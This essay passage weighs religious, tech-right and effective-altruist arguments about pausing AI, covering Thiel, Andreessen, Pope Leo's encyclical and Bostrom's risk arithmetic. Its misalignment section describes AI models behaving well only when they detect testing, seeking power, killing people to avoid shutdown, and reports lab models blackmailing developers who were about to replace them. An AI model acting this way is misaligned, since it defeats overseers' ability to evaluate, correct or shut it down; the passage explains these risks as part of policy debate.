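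This is a good reason to be careful about what a pause would require. Douthat had complained that Pope Leo was relying on a benign world authority that does not exist, and Thiel fears that someone will create a world authority that is not benign. But most of the proposals under discussion would require much less. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies, and Noonan wants limits on computing power and a halt to research on AI that improves itself. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades, and this has not led to a world government. Thiel would need to explain why inspecting data centers would be different.

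Thiel's theology makes his argument worse, because it treats a warning of disaster as a bad sign whether or not the warning is true. If an asteroid were on its way, the astronomers who said so would also be talking about existential risk and asking governments to cooperate. Thiel looks suspicious by the same standard, since he has spent years warning large audiences about the end of the world. Reading AI through prophecy is also not much use for choosing a policy, because two Christians who do it have settled on opposite enemies. Kingsnorth finds the dark power in the machine, while Thiel finds it in the people who would regulate the machine.

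First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* describes Thiel as seeing the modern world caught between two dangers, "Antichrist or Armageddon", and he treats this as a real political dilemma. But if both outcomes are possible, someone has to weigh them, and calling one of them the Antichrist does not help with that.

Lichtenberg finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, any more than Amodei's stake in Anthropic refutes his warnings. Lichtenberg's better objection is that the argument ends debate, because nobody can discuss whether a particular safety rule is well designed with people who think the rule serves the Antichrist. Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, thinks the idea deserves attention even from people who aren't religious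 because it gives them a place to start thinking about such large dangers, but it also makes it harder for them to reconsider later.

### Andreessen mocks the pope

On 7 November 2025, six months before his encyclical, Pope Leo posted on X about AI. He asked its builders to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work" and to develop systems that reflect "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life", but he did not ask for a pause, a law or a regulator.

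Andreessen reposted the pope's message with a picture of a GQ journalist looking skeptical. She had recently interviewed the actress Sydney Sweeney and asked about her controversial jeans advertisement. Many people online had made the journalist's face a symbol of the humorless progressive scold, so Andreessen was presumably casting the pope in that role. He deleted the post after a backlash, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash*. *Big Tech Thinks It's Bigger Than God* (2025), a statement from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that he and his peers treat being asked for anything as "a cardinal sin".

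One deleted joke is weak evidence of Andreessen's beliefs, but it fits his manifesto, which lists "tech ethics", "social responsibility" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". Someone who thinks this would hear a request for moral discernment as the start of a demand for control. The manifesto also says that material abundance "opens the space for religion", but Andreessen apparently did not think that space included the pope talking to engineers about engineering.

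### What a human being is

Andreessen thinks the planet is badly underpopulated and wants 50 billion people or more, so it would be unfair to call him antihuman. He also opposes a universal basic income because he says it would turn people into "zoo animals", when man was meant "to be useful, to be productive, to be proud". Many conservatives would agree, and so might anyone who disliked Kokotajlo's picture of humans sipping margaritas while AI ran the world.

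Usefulness is a dangerous basis for human dignity if AI is about to outperform people at nearly everything. Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by trading with others. This principle implies that people would still have something to sell, but not that they could live on what they earned. Those who believe that people are made in the image of God do not have this problem, since on that view a person who loses an income because nobody wants to hire them is still worth just as much.

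Andreessen has a strong reply, which is that teaching that a sick child has infinite worth does not cure her, but a medicine AI helps to discover might. People who believe in human dignity should therefore want that medicine quickly. The religious writers can accept this and still object to anything that would cause human extinction. They disagree more sharply with Thiel, because he wants to change human nature, and Pope Leo warned against treating the human being as something to be surpassed.

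### Whether progress is good in itself

Andreessen writes, "We believe everything good is downstream of growth." He argues that when an economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, and he expects infighting and collapse to follow. Thiel also gives progress a religious meaning. Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order* quotes his 2015 essay "Against Edenism", in which he praises a "Judeo-Western optimism" that expects people to master chaos and nature. He reads Genesis as the beginning of a movement from chaos to order that humans are supposed to continue, whereas Noonan saw in Eden a warning against reaching too high.

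Nuclear power is the best evidence for the tech right's side. Andreessen thinks blocking it was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. Countries that gave up on reactors for fear of a disaster often burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. Anyone who favors an AI pause ought to explain why it would not repeat that mistake.

Part of the answer is that the same physics produced the bomb, and hardly anyone regrets that governments tried to slow its spread. Fast progress was good in one branch of nuclear technology and would have been terrible in the other, so whether progress is good depends on what people are making. Noonan raised this question in October 2026 when she asked what AI was for. The comparison also supports treating different kinds of AI differently. A legislature could limit research on AI that improves itself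 without restricting software that reads X-rays. That would lose some benefits, because general-purpose models may speed up medicine too, but far fewer than Andreessen's arguments against stopping AI suggest.

### Who may be trusted with power

Both sides distrust powerful people, but Noonan distrusts the executives who are building AI, while Andreessen distrusts the ones who ask for regulation. He borrows a story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers supported them because a ban would make smuggling profitable. In his version, the Baptists are researchers who fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want regulation to keep out competitors. He says the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to shrink the big banks, but by his account the banks took control of the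 reform and grew larger.

This objection to licensing schemes is stronger than any argument the columnists make for them. It also uses Noonan's own premise against her, because if people cannot be trusted with great power, it makes little sense to give more of it to officials who already have police and armies. Andreessen prefers markets because sellers who behave badly lose customers, so markets do not depend on people being good.

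Market discipline works when customers who get hurt can shop elsewhere next time, but it can't protect people who die because of a product they never bought. This is why even keen defenders of free markets usually accept some rules about explosives. So the columnists' strongest position is that neither companies nor governments should be able to act without an outside check. That check would also have to cover governments that buy AI, because the trusting officials in Kokotajlo's scenario are as dangerous as any executive.

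Republicans fought over AI in 2025 and 2026. Steve Bannon's radio program had a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, long before most politicians had an opinion on the subject. Besides making the usual populist complaints, people like Bannon objected to AI because they thought its makers wanted to move beyond the human. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal evaluation before deploying them. The White House's technology advisers took the other side. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favor it, which is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. After the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI, Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state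 AI laws in court.

The dispute was over whether anyone outside the companies could block a system before its release. Hawley's bill would have given that power to the federal government. Sacks and his allies wanted to keep the states from having it, and did not want to replace state laws with anything nearly as strict. The party's free-market wing was asking Washington to overrule the states, even though a conservative who dislikes federal power might have been expected to take the states' side.

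### Whether China settles the matter

Andreessen thinks the greatest danger from AI is that China will lead the world in it and spread its surveillance system abroad. He proposes the strategy he says Ronald Reagan used in the Cold War: "We win, they lose." The argument has proved persuasive. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that in July 2023 he described how much the mood in Washington changed once someone brought up China.

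Thiel used the same argument against the pope. National Catholic Reporter recounts that at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, he said Leo was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". He reasoned that the encyclical might influence American policymakers but China's leaders would ignore it, so it could slow only one side. The audience laughed. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, heard a wartime mentality in the remark, in which whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy. Thiel has a point that moral appeals have more effect in countries where people are free to act on them, but this is true of every moral appeal, including those that Christians made against slavery, and is no reason to stop making them.

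The accelerationists' best reply to the columnists is that losing to China might also be permanent. A dictatorship with far better AI than its rivals could watch all its subjects and perhaps never fall. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely can reasonably fear this more. Noonan's better answer is that the winner may not be able to control the system either, but this addresses the fear only if misalignment is a serious risk. Rivalry with China therefore cannot settle the matter until people have some idea how likely misalignment is, and Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster does not help them estimate that.

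His program is also hard to reconcile with his fear of China. He wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which anyone, including the Chinese army, can download, modify and run. A government that thought Chinese AI was the greatest danger would at least consider keeping the most powerful models off the internet.

Republican voters seem more cautious than either investor. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation more when it comes to AI. Among Republicans, 73 percent chose safety, 18 percent chose innovation and 10 percent were not sure. The margin of error was 4 points for the whole sample and would be larger for Republicans alone, but not nearly large enough to close that gap. Forty-two percent of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, and 28 percent thought he put safety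 first.

The question is crude, though, because safety could mean protecting children from chatbots as easily as preventing extinction, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing it. A Politico poll from the same week came closer to the real choice. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the poll's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to slow down if America might fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

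## How these writers differ from effective altruists

Andreessen wants AI developed quickly because he thinks people will die if it is delayed. Effective altruists also count lives, but many want AI companies to slow down because they include the lives a misaligned AI might end. They argue that AI could kill everyone and calculate how much that possibility should matter. Noonan, Douthat and the religious writers accept parts of the argument but hardly ever do the calculation.

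### The misalignment argument

The blogger Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, gives a short version of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will become better than people at almost every task of economic or military value.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the world instead of just answering questions, because buyers want that. A factory owner would rather have AI that runs the factory than AI that gives advice about it.
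3. Nobody can specify what these systems will want, or check it afterward. Developers first train a model to predict text and then reward it for behavior they like.
4. Systems that want something different from what we want, and are better than we are at getting it, will reshape the world to suit themselves.

Developers can train away the failures they notice, but Linch gives several reasons to expect this to stop working as AI improves. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so they can behave well for the test. They will also meet situations unlike anything in their training. The better they become at pursuing goals, the more likely they are to protect themselves and those goals. In some laboratory tests, models have already tried to blackmail developers who were about to replace them.

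An AI system might seek power only as a means to another goal. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system told to cure a disease and one told to win at chess would both have some reason to acquire them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The system might then kill people to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. People might also die as a side effect, for example if the system made the planet much colder so that data centers ran better.

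Dario Amodei, who also fears misalignment, distrusts this kind of reasoning. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström quotes Amodei's complaint that people who don't build AI are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei has learned something reassuring in the laboratory, he should say what it is. That is a fair request, but long arguments are more likely to be wrong than they sound, even when nobody can point to the faulty step. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a 41 percent chance. At 50 percent for each step, the whole argument has about a 6 percent chance.

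The argument seems weakest where it infers that AI with different goals from ours would cause human deaths. People live with employers and governments whose goals differ from theirs, partly because each side needs the other. The argument therefore depends on AI becoming so capable that it no longer needs our cooperation.

### Counting lives

Even a 6 percent chance of extinction is a lot. Effective altruists judge how much by using expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, close to the figure Evan Hubinger gave in September 2026, then 10 percent of about 8 billion lives is 800 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over many worlds facing the same odds, not a prediction, since in this simple example either everyone dies or nobody does. The average lets people compare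 extinction with other dangers.

At 0.1 percent, the figure falls to 8 million, about as many people as die from all causes in seven weeks. That would still be a terrible loss, but people would have to weigh it against hunger and malaria. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) similarly wrote that, on views that count only existing people, sudden extinction is "in the same big ballpark" as other continuing tragedies.

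Longtermists also count people who have not been born. Stefan Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living for a century. That makes 100 million billion future people. A 10 percent risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 million billion lives, and a 0.1 percent risk would mean an expected loss of 100,000 billion. Making the risk a hundred times smaller therefore changes little in practice, because either loss is vastly greater than the death of everyone now alive.

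These enormous numbers depend on humanity surviving everything else for a billion years. If some other disaster would drive us extinct within a thousand years, there would be only 100 billion future people to lose. The calculation also treats failing to bring someone into existence as being as bad as killing someone, which many philosophers doubt.

### The cost of a three-year delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 186 million over three years. If AI would have saved all of them, a three-year pause would need to cut the chance of extinction by about 2.3 percentage points to save as many people as would die during it.

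A pause that cut the risk from 10 percent to 7 would save 240 million expected lives and lose at most 186 million. But if the risk were 0.1 percent to begin with, even a pause that eliminated it would save only 8 million, fewer than the 19 million lost if AI could have prevented a tenth of deaths. So people who count only those now alive can disagree about whether a pause is a good idea because they disagree about the probability.

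For longtermists, a three-year delay hardly matters. In 2003, Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies might mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. But because the galaxies will last for billions of years, he concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a three-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about three in a billion.

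Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches a very different answer because it considers only existing people and counts their years of life instead of their deaths. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping their bodies as healthy as a 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97 percent. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. When he allows for safety research that gradually reduces the danger, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

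An average is a poor guide to what people would accept. At a 97 percent risk, everyone would die almost immediately in 97 cases out of 100, and in the other three people would live for many centuries. Häggström objects that hardly anyone would agree to these odds, that Bostrom never mentions consent, and that his calculation leaves out future generations. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view that only existing people count. Häggström thought the paper uncharacteristic of Bostrom, but Bostrom's 2003 article had already said that people who held this view should put more emphasis on speed.

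Secular writers also disagree about when a pause should come. Bostrom would move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. In the main model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause does more good early than late, and from about the sixteenth month of rapid progress a pause makes things worse. By then the existing AI is dangerous, so people remain exposed to it during the pause, and safety research has less future danger left to prevent. The paper concedes that Bostrom's later pause could still be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive.

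### Pride, distrust and dignity

Noonan's case for a pause depends on AI makers' ignorance, pride and record, and she puts no number on any of these. Leah Libresco Sargeant's argument in *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid* (2026) does not depend on any estimate of the risk of extinction. She thinks idolaters want too little as well as too much, since they want a god small enough to be safe. Her example is a woman who likes having an AI boyfriend because she can turn him off.

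These writers' arguments depend somewhat less on accurate estimates. If Hubinger's 10 percent were a wild guess, Noonan would still have her reasons for distrusting companies that test their own products. She would also be unlikely to accept a gamble with everyone's survival in exchange for a promise of 1,400-year lives. A person who believes in human dignity can say that no company has the right to risk other people's lives without asking them, however good the average result. Häggström reaches much the same conclusion by arguing from consent, without any religious premise.

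These columnists cannot say how long a pause should last or how many deaths from the delay would be acceptable. Noonan asked for a few years in 2023, but her premises give no reason to prefer three years to thirty. A company's pride would be just as sinful if its risk of causing a catastrophe were one in a billion rather than one in ten, but only the higher risk would be an emergency.

Riedener shows that a Christian can treat extinction as extremely important without adding up future lives. He starts from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who thought that individuals may be celibate but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. Riedener therefore argues that wiping ourselves out would be a complete and irreversible failure. Aquinas also called pride the worst of sins and reserved decisions over life and death for God. According to Riedener, a species that accidentally destroyed itself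 with a technology it could not control would be guilty of pride on an enormous scale.

Riedener's argument is better than Noonan's argument that AI's makers want to be God, because it locates the pride in taking the risk and so doesn't depend on knowing executives' motives. But he limits it to cases where humanity dies out before another form of intelligence replaces it, so it fits an engineered virus better than a superintelligence that kills us and survives. The two groups also overlap. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, written for a Catholic publication, is part of a research project on how the Church could engage with longtermism.

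### Mowshowitz and Schneider on the encyclical

Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears superintelligence and does not share Pope Leo's faith, went through *Magnifica humanitas* paragraph by paragraph in *RTMH*. He was glad a pope had taken AI seriously and agreed that people can steer the technology and should not leave its direction to markets and rivalry. He especially liked Leo's statement that developers have "cultivated" AI systems more than "built" them, because many people pretend to understand AI better than they do.

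He thinks Leo is wrong to deny that AI can think, and that this denial led Leo to leave out superintelligence and write only about "relatively mundane" dangers. He also rejects Leo's economics, especially the idea that governments should make companies create and protect jobs. He thinks redistributing money would do much less harm.

The first two complaints are less closely connected than Mowshowitz suggests, because the misalignment argument does not depend on what a machine experiences. John Clark Levin notes that the Church's previous document on AI, from January 2025, had already mentioned both catastrophic risk and AI that broadly outperforms humans.

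Leo also asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Mowshowitz thinks Leo would slow the spread of AI through society, which he says "helps no one". A rule that keeps diagnostic software out of hospitals for three years, for example, would not stop a laboratory from training something more dangerous. Mowshowitz also thinks Leo's proposed treaty on military technology should instead cover the most advanced AI.

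Nathan Schneider claims that Leo is countering secular apocalypses, which could also apply to Bostrom's calculation, which weighs everyone's death against lives of 1,400 years. But if Mowshowitz is right that Leo never considers superintelligence, Leo can counter such predictions only by offering people something else to hope for. That hope may keep them from neglecting workers and children while they wait for the end, but it gives them no reason to think the predictions are false.

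### A safe superintelligence that leaves people idle

If a superintelligence did exactly what its makers intended, cured every disease and took every job, someone counting lives would consider it a triumph. An effective altruist can also take into account that people without work may be unhappy, but this makes little difference. In Bostrom's simple model, if life afterward were only half as good as life now, the acceptable risk of killing everyone would fall from 97 percent to 94 percent.

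Bostrom also wrote "Deep Utopia", a book arguing that life could stay meaningful without work, though Häggström suspects that most readers would find its scenarios repellent. Leo disagrees with Bostrom, calling work "a requirement of the human condition" and saying that financial assistance to the poor "cannot become the sole response", in a passage quoted in *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (Umphrey, 2026). The headline of Crux's *In the AI revolution, Leo XIV wants a third way* (2026) places him between "Terminator" and "Wall-E", a film in which machines wait on helpless humans.

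Leo has a point that survival is not enough. But retired people often live well without jobs, which suggests that people need something worth doing more than they need a job.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that every problem except alignment can wait, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the rest. This may be true of cancer, but it is less convincing about idleness, because people who asked a machine to work out what to do with their lives would be handing over one more thing they used to do themselves.

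### Merging humans with machines

Suppose people gradually replace parts of their brains and bodies until their descendants have little in common with us. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which Riedener quotes, refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the destruction of its potential, and does not mention humans. The descendants would count as survivors, and so might machines that had replaced us entirely, if their future was desirable. Someone who cares only about the number of good lives could consider this a success, while Leo, who warns against treating human beings as something to be surpassed, would consider it a disaster.

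Leo thinks that people often flourish through their limitations, "not despite" them. Mowshowitz finds this ironic from a pope who promises eternal life. A Christian can reply, as Douthat did to Thiel, that eternal life is a gift from God and not something engineers can supply. But Leo also accepts that relieving suffering is wise, so his readers need some way to tell a cure from an attempt to escape being human. A drug that stopped aging would be harder to classify than a pacemaker.

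Bostrom's 97 percent limit on acceptable risk depends on AI extending life to 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, his formula would put the limit at 33 percent. So a reader who does not want to live for centuries has much less reason to accept the risk of haste.

### Moral standing for AI

Effective altruists generally care about what a being can feel, not its species, so most would want to count AI systems' suffering if those systems could suffer. Breakthrough Journal's *Magnifica Anthropocene* contrasts this outlook with the encyclical, which it reads as arguing mainly that humans are special. Better AI would not change Leo's mind, Umphrey explains, because Leo holds that a person's worth rests on the capacity to know and love God. A machine could reason perfectly about ethics and always act well without acquiring that worth.

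In his 2003 article, Bostrom estimated that nearby galaxies could support vastly more minds running on computers than living human beings. If every mind counts equally, as the impartial view holds, human interests could become too small to affect the total, and a company might add millions of interests to one side of a moral question by copying a file. Leo's view rules this out, but if he is wrong about what AI can feel, it would also permit a company to make millions of copies that suffer.

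Chris Olah told the Vatican audience that his team had found internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant. As long as nobody knows, it seems reasonable to avoid cruelty to AI systems without giving them as much weight as people.

Mowshowitz also raises a safety problem. He thinks Leo's denial discourages people from treating AI systems as minds even when trying to predict what the systems will do. A guard would do his job poorly if he refused to consider what a prisoner might be planning. But people can ask what an AI system is trying to achieve without deciding whether it feels anything.

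### A tiny risk with enormous stakes

If an experiment had one chance in a hundred million of ending humanity, the expected death toll would be 80 among people alive now, which a government might accept in exchange for a useful medicine. The toll rises to a billion if Riedener's future people are counted, so a strict longtermist would put stopping the experiment ahead of almost any ordinary cause. Noonan would probably pay no attention to odds like these, though she might question the scientists' motives.

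Her instinct is sound in one respect, because nobody can tell a chance of one in a hundred million from one in ten billion. The answer therefore depends on a number that somebody made up, and anyone could demand obedience by describing large enough stakes. Infinite stakes make this worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a view on which a future without extinction has infinite value. On that view, no finite benefit could justify any risk of extinction, and multiplying probability by loss could not even rank a small risk below a large one, because both expected losses would be infinite.

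It would be a mistake to ignore every small risk, since even a 0.1 percent chance that AI kills everyone means 8 million expected deaths. At 10 percent, the figure is 800 million, so even someone who thinks longtermism is absurd has reason to worry about AI without counting future people.

### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and self-described conservative, tried to recast the secular case in a speech to about 1,200 people at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He began with extinction, which he thought more likely than not if anyone built superintelligence. But he had noticed that many people seemed oddly unconcerned about extinction because they found it too speculative or distant. So he spent most of the speech on what would happen if everyone survived.

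He said superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. Students would learn nothing, husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and AI lovers would make human ones seem disappointing. He compared the arrival of AI systems to mass immigration by beings that would never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god. On China, he argued that two countries racing toward the same cliff could easily agree to stop, but this is true only if both governments believe the danger is real.

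Miller thought the speech went well. He tried to start from beliefs his listeners already held, and he got good questions, requests from conservative media and an interview with Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's program. This suggests that he interested people, but he did not measure whether he changed their minds.

When Miller described the speech to effective altruists, one asked whether it was manipulative to talk as if he shared the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he did not mind modest genetic selection but opposed replacing humanity with machines. He thought too many atheists working on AI safety had dismissed religion and lost potential allies. Another critic challenged his claim that people who know more about AI fear it more. Miller narrowed the claim to people who know more about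 AI risk. This is weaker evidence, because people who are already worried are more likely to study the risk.

Miller's version of the argument also supports a different conclusion. Many people who fear misalignment would build superintelligence once they knew how to make it safe. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to favor building it eventually. But if a safe superintelligence would still ruin work, marriage and religion, no safety test could justify building one. Miller therefore asked for a global shutdown and wanted people to treat developers of superintelligence as traitors to their species. Conservatives who agreed with him might join effective altruists in demanding a three-year pause, but the alliance could end once the effective altruists thought the danger had passed.
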